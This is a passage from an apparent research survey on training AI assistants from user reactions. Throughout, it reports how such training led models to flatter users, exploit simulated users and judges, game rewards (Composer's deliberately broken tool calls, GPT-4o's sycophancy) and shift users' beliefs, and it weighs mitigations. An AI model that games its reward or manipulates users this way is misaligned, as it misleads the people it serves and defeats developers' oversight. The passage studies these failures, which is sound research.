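The 28% increase is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. In absolute terms, it is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The interval for the moderate version is about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness figures come from a reward model trained on expert annotations, so by a standard independent of the users, the responses got worse as users' reactions got warmer.

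People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model therefore gave high scores to farewells, so the policy began to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. The aggressive version said it repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

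These goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. If every extra goodbye had attracted hearts at twice the average rate, the total would have risen by only about 2%. Han and colleagues suspect that a more cheerful tone contributed, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The live test therefore suggests that the model's new manner drew more hearts from real users as well as higher scores from the reward model. It doesn't show whether users felt better or felt the same but had a friendlier message to put a heart on.

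Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones and sometimes marked down correct refusals. They tried filtering annoyed reactions to refusals out of its training data, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on the separate safety reward instead. The refusal check for WildReward, by contrast, had a large effect.

Programmers can test the code an assistant gives them, so their reactions should depend less on how confident the assistant sounds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do with it. Cursor can collect interactions, turn them into rewards, and update, test and release the model in about five hours. In a live comparison, this training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and increased edits that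 stayed in the user's code by 2.28%. The second result makes the first more convincing, because users who merely liked the assistant's manner would probably still delete code that didn't work.

At one point Composer began to ask clarifying questions when it would otherwise have made a risky edit. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so asking a question let it avoid the lower score that bad code could bring. User reactions didn't cause this, though it might look like a way of managing the user. The developers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed that part of the reward. An earlier loophole was also unrelated to the user's feelings. The developers were discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

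Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done, and that every attempt becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly, since most feedback on an edit arrives within an hour, and for faults that show up in a number the developers already watch. Users might not quickly notice that their trust is misplaced, and the developers would see an improvement because there would be fewer dissatisfied messages. The post doesn't explain how a follow-up message becomes a reward, so it is unclear how closely this system resembles a fixed judge. OpenClaw-RL is a better-documented case of a judge that reads such messages.

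The best-known failure is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. OpenAI blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

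The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off" before the release, but the company went ahead because the model did well with users in A/B tests. User approval therefore influenced both the reward and the decision to release. If flattery raises approval in both cases, the A/B tests can't serve as a check on the reward.

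The thumbs ratings came from participants, so this was a failure of the scoring method that a fixed judge is meant to replace. A single release also has no control group, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

### What users approve of when nobody is training

A model may pick up harmful habits from approval only if users approve of harmful responses. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such approval in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

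Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 was severe. In some of these, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. In a set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline for all three kinds of risk.

This is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. Such conversations are more common on personal subjects like relationships, where people may be more likely to give a thumbs-up whatever the assistant writes. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may really want to defer to an assistant. A conversation with the potential for harm also may not lead to any. The Decoder reports that the pattern of higher approval reversed in some cases. Some users did regret sending messages that the assistant had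 written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me", and a thumbs-up given at the time of the conversation can't reflect regret that comes later.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes favoured the response with more disempowerment potential. A separate reward model can therefore favour some of the same responses that users do. Removing the user's thanks from the transcript would not correct a preference that the reward model already had.

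### Fixed scores and simulated users

A strict enough standard should keep a user's feelings from affecting the reward. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained assistants to handle requests that require changes to a database, such as booking a business trip under a company's travel rules. A program computes the reward from the difference between the resulting database and the correct one, with a penalty for breaking the rules, so the user's thanks and complaints don't affect it. With this method, the false confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues would have received no reward, since the database would have contained no booking.

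Zeng and colleagues trained an assistant with a language model playing the customer, and compared two settings of the customer's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. With the more predictable customer, the assistant's reward rose faster and higher. This assistant's test performance stayed high when the same language model played the customer. When a different model did, performance rose and then declined, and on retail tasks the decline was sharp after about 600 to 700 training steps. The assistant trained with the more varied customer earned less reward during training but eventually did better with the unfamiliar model.

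Zeng and colleagues conclude that the assistant had learned to exploit the predictable simulator, for instance with phrasing that drew out extra hints. They infer this from the scores and show no such exchanges, so the assistant may simply have become used to a narrow range of customers. In either case, the customer's replies affected a reward that ignored them. The assistant needs those replies to find out what to book, and the booking determines the score. With d for the state of the database, the chain is

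aₜ → uₜ₊₁ → aₜ₊₁ → d → r

Hiding the replies from the judge wouldn't remove this dependence, and a developer usually wouldn't want to remove it, because drawing out what a customer needs is part of the assistant's job. The fixed target also limits what the assistant can gain by influencing the customer, since talking the customer into a different flight would leave the database further from the correct version.

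Most conversations have no database to check, so developers use a judge or reward model to assess the text. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did this for counselling, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. They compared the reward with scores on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, to detect reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

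In their multi-turn experiment, a simulator played the patient and the assistant replied up to four times. The reward model scored each reply from the conversation up to that point, and every reply received credit for the average score. A patient's reaction to one reply could therefore affect the scores of later ones, as with the judge of Naous and colleagues. This makes the experiment the closest match to a fixed judge that reads user replies.

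The reward rose throughout training, while the MindEval score improved at first and then declined. But the same thing had happened when the assistant wrote only one reply to an existing conversation, where it couldn't affect any patient. In that version, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The score for how natural the replies sounded fell the most, from 3.29 to 2.52. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

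Most of the habits that Baldo and colleagues describe are stylistic. In both versions, the assistant learned to ask several questions in one reply and to offer the patient a choice of answers. It could have learned these habits from quirks of the reward model, regardless of what the patient wrote back. Offering a choice of answers does shape the patient's next message, but the experiment doesn't test whether that raised later scores.

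It also doesn't rule out subtler influence. Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 replies or conversations at a time and name undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to score highly. This works well for finding a repeated opening word. A gradual tendency to leave patients more reassured than they should be would be harder to find, because it would show in the patients' beliefs and not in any particular phrase.

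Baldo and colleagues turned each pattern into a penalty, which a second model applied during training. In the version with one reply, the final MindEval score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. These penalties worked better than the one for flattery in the bicycle example, probably because the patterns were easy to recognise and the researchers kept adding penalties as new patterns appeared. They also tried retraining the reward model once, with about 15,000 extra comparisons that marked the known patterns as bad. This was less successful, because the assistant exploited the retrained model too, mostly in new ways.

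### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same policy twice under the same fixed judge, once with the user's replies visible to the judge and once with them hidden, so it is hard to say how much of a policy's behaviour comes from the replies. Baldo and colleagues varied the number of exchanges, but changing from one reply to four also changes what the policy practises. Naous and colleagues compared a judge that didn't see the next message with the simulated user's own ratings, so they changed who gave the score as well as what it was based on.

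The comparison would need the same opening messages, user simulator and scoring instructions in both runs. In the run that hides the user's replies, the judge would have to score the assistant's messages without seeing any of those replies, including earlier ones. This might make some of the assistant's messages hard to follow, so the developer should first check how accurately the judge scores such transcripts.

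The results would also need separate measures of the quality of the advice, as assessed by someone who can check it and doesn't see the user's reaction, and of what the user believes afterwards, such as how many repairs a day the would-be mechanic expects to do. Training with visible replies should make users more confident without improving the advice if the replies mainly reward influence, and should improve the advice if they mainly help the judge find errors. The replies could do both, and a single score for the conversation wouldn't show that.

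Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since at Lambert's prices a language model could judge two runs the size of Suh and colleagues' for under $2,000.

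## Hiding or rewriting user replies before judging

The most direct way to stop thanks and complaints from affecting a score is to remove them from what the judge sees. In the chain aₜ → zₜ₊₁ → uₜ₊₁ → r, this changes only the last link, which is how much the user's reply affects the score. The assistant can still change the user's state of mind, and that state still shapes the reply.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it should cut |
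|---|---|---|---|
| Response-only scoring | The conversation up to one response | A score for that response | Everything the user says next |
| Removing reactions | The transcript without thanks and complaints | A score for the transcript | Approval and disapproval |
| Instructing the judge | The whole transcript and an order to disregard reactions | A score for the transcript | Approval and disapproval |
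| Passing on content | The assistant's messages and facts taken from the replies | A score, or a better answer to learn from | Approval and disapproval, but not the facts |

To see where each design leaks information about the user's state of mind, suppose the overconfident version of the bicycle conversation had continued. The user writes, "Thank you so much! This is exactly what I needed. Which van should I buy?" The assistant says it is glad the user feels ready and recommends a van that can carry enough parts for twelve repairs. The user then asks for help with a resignation letter.

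### Scoring each response without what follows

Hiding the user's next message from the judge keeps the user's reaction to a response out of that response's reward only if training credits each response with its own score alone.

If developers average the scores over the conversation instead, so that the assistant learns to plan ahead, the thanks can still count through the score for the van recommendation. Even a judge that gave thanks no weight could favour the overconfident policy, because the first answer affects what the user asks next. A user who believes in the plan asks which van to buy, which is easy to answer well. A doubtful user may ask how to make money on six repairs a day, which is hard. Suppose the judge typically gives 0.9 to an answer about vans and 0.7 to an answer to the harder question. With 20% of users trusting the candid policy and 80% the overconfident one, the scores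 are:

| Policy | First answer | Second answer, on average | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Overconfident | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The overconfident policy now wins with a reply weight of zero. The judge could prevent this by marking down the van answer for going along with a bad plan, but only if it detected that the plan was bad.

Crediting each response with only its own score puts the candid answer ahead again, by 0.80 to 0.74, but it also removes the reason to plan. If an assistant first asks how far apart the customers live, that question may get a low score because it doesn't answer anything yet, and it gets no credit for the better estimate that follows.

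Hiding the reply also helps less if the judge has to predict the user's satisfaction, as a generic judge does in the satisfaction benchmark by Wang and colleagues. That judge is instructed to assess whether the response is relevant and usable, but it may still score the overconfident answer highly if it predicts that the would-be mechanic will enjoy the praise.

A user's reactions in other conversations can also reach the judge. In one version of reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a method developed by Jin and colleagues, responses are scored without any later messages. A model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them, and training favours the best over the worst. The reward model also receives a "persona", a summary of up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond, which a language model writes from the user's past messages. Using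 personas in this training raised the win rate for personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0%. But if a flattering assistant has taught someone to expect encouragement, "likes encouragement" may become part of the standard for scoring the next answer.

Showing the judge only the response removes both the user's reactions and facts about the situation, such as that the code didn't run, or that the user can't drive and has no use for advice about vans.

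### Deleting the reactions

A narrower edit removes only the approval and disapproval from the transcript. A filter, probably another language model, deletes the reactions or replaces them with something like "OK". The user's message about the van becomes "Which van should I buy?", and an error message stays as it is.

The question about the van and the request for a resignation letter still show that the user has accepted the plan. The assistant also refers to the deleted thanks when it says it is glad the user feels ready. The filter could edit that remark too, but then the judge would be scoring text that the policy didn't write.

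Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how much of a hidden message a model can recover from the other speaker's side of the conversation. They hid one speaker's messages and had Claude Sonnet 4 reconstruct them one at a time. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 5, how closely each reconstruction matched the purpose of the real message, such as asking or confirming something.

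| What the model saw | Everyday written dialogues | Unscripted video chats |
|---|---|---|
| The other speaker's earlier messages | 2.75 | 1.53 |
| Also that speaker's next message | 3.42 | 1.58 |
| Also the length of each message | 3.60 | 2.06 |

Seeing the next message helped considerably in the written dialogues, which are probably closer to typed conversations with an assistant. Knowing the length of the missing text helped in both, so a filter shouldn't leave a gap the size of what it deletes. Ebert and colleagues also found that a model could summarise a conversation well from one side, without first reconstructing the other. So a judge could probably still follow an edited transcript, but for the same reason it could often work out what the filter had removed.

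Deleting user replies also gives the assistant a new way to cheat, because its own messages become the only evidence of how the user feels. It could write "I'm glad that cleared everything up" to someone who had just complained. A judge reading the edited transcript might count the remark as a sign of success, because the complaint that contradicts it is gone.

Even an imperfect filter can change which policy wins. At a reply weight of 0.3, the overconfident policy gains 0.108 from its users' trust and loses 0.042 through worse advice, so it falls behind once the filter blocks more than about 61% of the gain. The quieter policy, which reassures users without ever calling the plan excellent, gains 0.081 and loses only 0.021, so the filter has to block about 74% of the gain before this policy falls behind.

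### Telling the judge to ignore them

Telling the judge to disregard thanks and complaints takes less work than building a filter and leaves all the evidence available to the judge. If the judge obeyed perfectly, the reply weight would be zero. Nobody seems to have tested this for user reactions, but two studies tested instructions to disregard an earlier verdict on the same work.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave judges a random low score as if it came from an earlier evaluation. On one summarisation task, this lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points out of 5. With a warning that the earlier score must not influence the judgement, the rating still fell by 0.46. The warning stopped the rating from depending on how low the earlier score was, but the rating was still lower whenever an earlier score was present. A judge might similarly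 disregard how warm a user's thanks are but still be influenced by their presence.

The same warning worked much better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories of compliance with the rules. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning. With the warning, the estimated drop was zero, although the 95% confidence interval extends about five points either way.

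Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code and query databases to check an AI agent's work. They added a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without a one-line instruction not to defer to a stated verdict.

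| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that the note turned wrong | 18% | 5% |
| Wrong verdicts that the note corrected | 30% | 12% |

The instruction prevented most of the harm, but it also removed most of the corrections. Brown and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so losing them matters less than it appears from the table. They also think the drop to 5% is optimistic, because they knew what kind of note to warn against.

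More checking would not solve the problem. In about two thirds of its harmful reversals, Sonnet had investigated properly and stated the right conclusion before deferring to the note. A judge of business advice has no database to query, so it would probably give up its own conclusion more easily.

User reactions may affect verdicts differently from these notes. The notes moved verdicts about half as much in the middle of the agent's record as in the judge's instructions. Thanks also appear inside the record, and they don't come from an expert. On four of the five datasets, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success, so complaints may sway judges more than thanks do. Judges also vary in how far they follow such signals. A review of related work in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) mentions judges that often ignored a wrong reference answer.

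If an instruction reduced the reply weight in the same proportion as it reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals, a weight of 0.3 would fall to about 0.08 and the candid policy would score higher than the overconfident one. If it worked as badly as it did on the summarisation task, the overconfident policy would still score higher.

### Passing on the facts without the verdict

The planted-error experiments suggested that most of a complaint's value lies in its claims about the answer. A developer could therefore have a model list the checkable claims in each reply, such as that the file isn't valid JSON, that the forecast leaves out driving time, or that the user has no licence. The judge would receive the assistant's messages and this list, and check each claim before using it.

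The list still depends on what the user noticed, and a trusting user notices less. The overconfident answer would probably come with an empty list, while the candid one might come with several objections. If the judge treated an empty list as a good sign, it would reward misplaced trust again, so it has to treat an empty list as no evidence either way.

Many replies also contain too little information to pass on. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that raw feedback often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. To turn "that doesn't work" into something useful, a model has to work out the cause, and it may adopt the user's view in the process. For example, it could list "I'm sure I can do twelve" as "the answer underestimates capacity".

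Two published methods use the content of replies without asking a judge to score the conversation. One compares the model's word choices with and without the reply in its context, and the other has a model rewrite the answer.

### Comparing word choices with and without the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that a model often answers better after seeing the user's complaint. They train the model to answer that way from the start.

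Call the conversation so far x, the assistant's response y and the user's reply o. The model computes the probability of each token in y, a token being a word or part of a word, and then does so again with o added to the prompt. The prompt introduces o as a future user message and tells the model to use it to guide the answer. The training signal for the i-th token is

Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log P(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

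Training makes tokens with a positive Aᵢ more probable and those with a negative Aᵢ less probable. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" has probability 0.60 without the complaint and 0.03 with it. Its Aᵢ is then log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, while the Aᵢ for "YES" may be close to zero. The method can therefore correct one part of a response and leave the rest alone, which a single score for the whole response can't do.

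Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 50,000 replies from 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. They also tried the same number of conversations chosen at random. These are the results for a model with eight billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
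|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the method needed no ratings, reward model or rewritten answers. A model half that size improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at mathematics and code.

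The method does not separate facts from approval. Relevant replies, including both corrections and positive reactions, produced strong signals. If the mechanic's thanks make the model more likely to write "excellent", training reinforces that word. Unrelated replies produced signals near zero, though a change of topic sometimes made the response slightly more probable.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that the method serves the user. They assume that the user chooses a reply with probability proportional to p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)), where r is the user's own unstated reward. They also assume that the model treats the reply as evidence about which response came before it, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The signal for the whole response is then

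log [P(y | x, o) / P(y | x)] = r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y)

where Z is a normalising term. Averaged over replies, this is the user's reward for the response minus log Z. That reward belongs to someone who has just read the response. If reading it changed what they want or believe, the target has moved, as it did when the conspiracy theories changed how Bob gave his ratings.

They call these assumptions idealised, and the second poorly describes why the method works. Given the reply "I said YES or NO only", a model that followed Bayes' rule would infer that the response had probably been too long, since long responses draw that complaint, and would make the long response more probable. In practice, the prompt tells the model to use the reply as guidance, so the signal depends on how closely the model follows the user's advice.

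### Turning complaints into better answers

The other version of RLHI uses complaints to produce pairs of answers. Jin and colleagues first find messages in which a user asks again and gives some feedback. They then ask a model to revise its earlier answer using that message. In the prompt, they tell the model not to make the revision much longer unless the user wants that, not to mention the feedback, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but they don't ask it whether the user is right.

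The revision becomes the preferred answer y⁺ and the original the rejected answer y⁻. Training then raises

log σ( β · [ log (π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)) − log (π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p)) ] )

where x is the conversation before the original answer, p is the user's persona, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training responds. The expression grows as the model comes to prefer the revision over the original more than the starting model did. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

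The complaint doesn't appear in the pair, so the model never has to predict or elicit a reaction, but the complaint still determines which answer counts as better.

Jin and colleagues compared this with a version in which the model wrote a new answer without seeing its earlier one or the user's feedback. OpenAI's o3 then compared each trained model's answers with the original ChatGPT answers, using conversations from 100 users. The figures are win rates:

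| Training | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| New answers without the feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Revisions guided by the feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |

This is some of the best evidence on how much we would lose by hiding the reply. The feedback accounts for 5.7 points of the overall gain of 19.5, but it added only 0.5 points on the standard test AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. The true loss is probably larger, because even the version without the feedback seems to have used complaints to choose which answers to replace. The judge also had instructions to decide as the user would, so the overall figures measure how well the answers suit users more than whether they are correct.

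The method depends heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discard a revision if a reward model, which reads the persona but not the complaint, scores it below the original. They also drop pairs that look unreliable, such as those whose two scores are far apart. Training raised the win rate by 23.4 points with this filtering and by only 2.5 without it. So although the method is meant to learn from user replies, much of its gain depends on a judge that doesn't see the complaint.

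### A user who corrects a right answer

Suppose the candid assistant says that one mechanic will manage about six repairs a day, and the user replies "That can't be right. I'm sure I'll do twelve."

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, the model rereads its answer with this message as guidance. If the probability of "six" falls from 0.70 to 0.20, the signal is log(0.20/0.70), or about −1.25, and training makes the correct figure less likely. If the model keeps its estimate and the probability stays at 0.70, the signal is zero and the message does no harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

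Under RLHI, the model would probably revise the answer to twelve. The safety clause in the prompt wouldn't prevent this, since an optimistic forecast isn't dangerous in the usual sense. The pair would then teach the model to prefer twelve to six unless the filter removed it, which would happen only if the reward model scored the correct answer higher. The reward model would be less likely to do so if the persona described the user as liking encouragement.

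The results of both papers leave this case open. Jin and colleagues tested feedback on mathematics, where it raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but their simulated users commented only on solutions that contained a real error. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a model adapts quickly to a simulated user's taste, beating its earlier version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 replies, and that its behavior reversed when the user's taste did. But they told the judge in those comparisons not to consider factual correctness.

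Models often accept a mistaken correction. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. When the first answer was wrong, the challenge was right. The table shows how often, on average, the models switched to the challenger's answer.

| Form of the challenge | First answer was right | First answer was wrong |
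|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be …" | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Full reasoning, as a follow-up message | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Both answers side by side, no user | 31.1% | 55.7% |

Flat assertion worked best, although it gave no reasons. By these figures, deferring to "The answer should be …" lowers accuracy whenever more than about 55% of the challenged answers were originally right. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may defer less often. The tested models could also see their whole first answer, whereas the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues reveals it one token at a time.

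The last row suggests an improvement to both methods. A developer could turn the user's correction into a second answer and have a judge compare it with the first, without saying which one the user prefers. Given the same reasoning, the models abandoned a correct answer 31% of the time in this format and 45% of the time when the reasoning came in a follow-up message. The judge can still choose wrongly if it lacks information about how many repairs a mechanic can manage, but the user's insistence doesn't add to the error.

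Real users do push back on right answers. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct. The figures show how often the user's next message disputed it:

| What the assistant did | Real users | Simulated users |
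|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected more often when the assistant correctly challenged them than when it endorsed their mistake. A method that treats every objection as a correction would therefore tend to penalise candour more than agreement. The gap is uncertain, because a second model's labels for a smaller sample put the rate of objection to correct challenges at 14%.

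The simulated users, played by a GPT model, mostly objected when the assistant was wrong, and sometimes disputed the claim they were supposed to believe. Other simulators were closer to real users in how much more they objected when challenged. A developer who tested either method with a simulator like the GPT model would see far more justified corrections than real users provide, and could easily miss the problem.

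## Keeping user replies and correcting for the user's state

Deleting or rewriting a user's reply tends to remove reports of real faults along with the effects of the user's trust and mood. Several other methods keep the reply and try to remove only the part of the reward that comes through trust and mood.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose training a policy on a "path-specific objective", which counts the effects of an action along some causal paths and ignores its effects along others. In their toy example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific objective computes every reward as if the person were still blocking the short way, so pushing gains nothing and the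 agent goes the long way.

In a conversation, the user's state of mind takes the place of the person on the path. A developer picks a reference policy and scores each message as if the user were in the state that the reference policy would have produced:

r = Σᵤ P(u | z̄, c, a) · J(c, a, u), with z̄ drawn from P(z | c, ā)

Here c is the conversation so far, a is the policy's message, ā is the message the reference policy would have sent, and z̄ is the state that ā would have left the user in. The judge J still reads a and the reply u still responds to it, but the user's state is z̄ instead of the state a would have produced.

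The table applies this to the bicycle example, with a reply weight of 0.3 and the candid policy as the reference. It includes the policy that explains the candid advice well and the policy that quietly reassures users.

| Policy | Quality of advice | Chance of thanks | Ordinary score | Score with the reference state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| Candid, well explained | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.794 | 0.686 |
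| Overconfident | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.752 | 0.644 |
| Quietly reassuring | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

With the reference state, every policy has a 0.42 chance of thanks, and the overconfident and quietly reassuring policies both earn less reward than the candid one. The correction works on the quietly reassuring policy even though the judge hasn't learned to recognise its wording, which is a big advantage over a penalty for flattery.

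User replies are worth keeping because they report faults as well as give thanks. The table doesn't show this benefit, and the thanks in it now add the same amount to every score. If the assistant writes a spreadsheet with a broken formula, a user in the reference state can still run into the problem and complain, which lowers the score.

A system can still influence the user's state after the incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the protected state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested this with a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent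 even when the system recommended topics at random.

Conversations could well be unstable in this sense. If a model has learned to flatter from human writing, and the flattery doesn't make its advice worse, the path-specific score gives it no reason to stop. The model might also exploit trust it gained by accident. In the ice cream example, an agent that sometimes acted at random occasionally pushed the person by mistake and then deliberately took the short way.

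### A simulated user with a frozen state

Nobody can read the overconfident answer while in the state of mind that the candid answer would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues point out that beyond a single step, even experiments can't measure such effects in general, though a simulation can compute them. A developer would therefore need a user simulator that represents the user's state explicitly, as those of Naous and colleagues do. The procedure might be:

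1. Show the simulator the reference policy's message and have it generate the user's state.
2. Keep the parts of that state that describe trust and mood.
3. Show the simulator the policy's actual message, together with the saved trust and mood, and have it write the reply.
4. Give the judge the transcript with this reply.

The second step is awkward because the simulated user's private thought after the candid answer might be "So I can only manage six a day", which makes no sense for someone who has just read that the plan is excellent. The developer has to discard that thought but still let the user form new beliefs about the actual message, because otherwise the user could never notice a fault in it. Farquhar and colleagues list both parts of this problem as open, noting that it is unclear how to divide a real situation into separate variables and that beliefs are hard to observe.

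They also suggest two simpler ways to set the state, either writing a rule for how it would normally change or freezing it at its starting value. In the recommender experiment, both worked nearly as well as simulating a reference policy. Whichever method the developer chooses, the saved state must not depend on anything the policy has done, even indirectly. In a long conversation, the simulator therefore has to keep updating the user's trust as if the reference policy had written every message. Otherwise, trust gained by the policy's first answer would affect the user's reply to its second.

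No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a conversational model this way. The result would depend heavily on the simulator, and even one that predicts ordinary replies well might be poor at simulating how a user would reply to one message while in the mood left by another.

### Why old conversations can't supply the missing reply

Companies have millions of real replies that would be convenient to use instead. But as Zhao and Jiang (2026) explain in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, if a developer changes the assistant's answer in an old conversation, the recorded reply no longer shows how the user would have reacted. A path-specific score needs a reply even further from the record, in which the user responds to one answer while in a mood shaped by another.

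A developer could try to reconstruct it by reweighting the replies. In the example, 20% of the people who read the overconfident answer remain doubtful. Counting their replies four times as much, and those of trusting users a quarter as much, would give the same mix of doubtful and trusting users as the candid policy. But a chat log doesn't record who was doubtful. People who resist praise probably also differ in other ways, such as knowing more about bicycle repair, so their replies may not show how an ordinary user would respond in a doubtful mood.

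Zhao and Jiang instead have a language model read an old conversation up to the assistant's answer and predict whether the next signal from the user will show that the problem was resolved. They can check this prediction against the recorded outcome, without a new reply. A second model reads the mistakes and proposes edits to the first model's written instructions, and the system keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on held-out conversations. Accuracy exceeded 75% on data from a sales assistant with equal numbers of resolved and unresolved cases, where guessing would give 50%.

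Some of the resulting instructions would be useful to any judge. These include warnings that "OK" may mean only that the user received the answer, not that they accept it, and that a tool can run successfully without the user adopting its result.

But the predictor doesn't solve the problem of influence. If the overconfident answer usually satisfies people, an accurate predictor will give it a high score. Zhao and Jiang acknowledge that they tested predictions only on answers already in the data. A policy trained to score well might write unfamiliar answers that exploit the predictor's mistakes. Zhao and Jiang also left out users whose silence was ambiguous, and they didn't test whether the predictor led to better answers.

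### Subtracting each user's usual level of approval

A simple way to correct for differences between users is to replace the reward r with r − b, where b is the user's average reward.

Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, use such a baseline in an assistant that learns which of a user's stored preferences to look up. The language model itself stays fixed, and the system adjusts only a small set of numbers for each user. It takes the reward from the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" subtract a point, words such as "thanks" or "continue" add up to one, and a sharp change of topic shrinks the result. The baseline is a running average:

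b ← (1 − α) · b + α · r

where α sets how fast it changes. If someone thanks the assistant every time, b approaches 1 and another "thanks" has almost no effect, while a complaint has a large one.

Hao and colleagues use the baseline b to reduce noise, which is its only effect. As long as b doesn't depend on the current message, subtracting it lowers the overconfident and candid policies' scores equally, so the overconfident policy stays 0.066 ahead.

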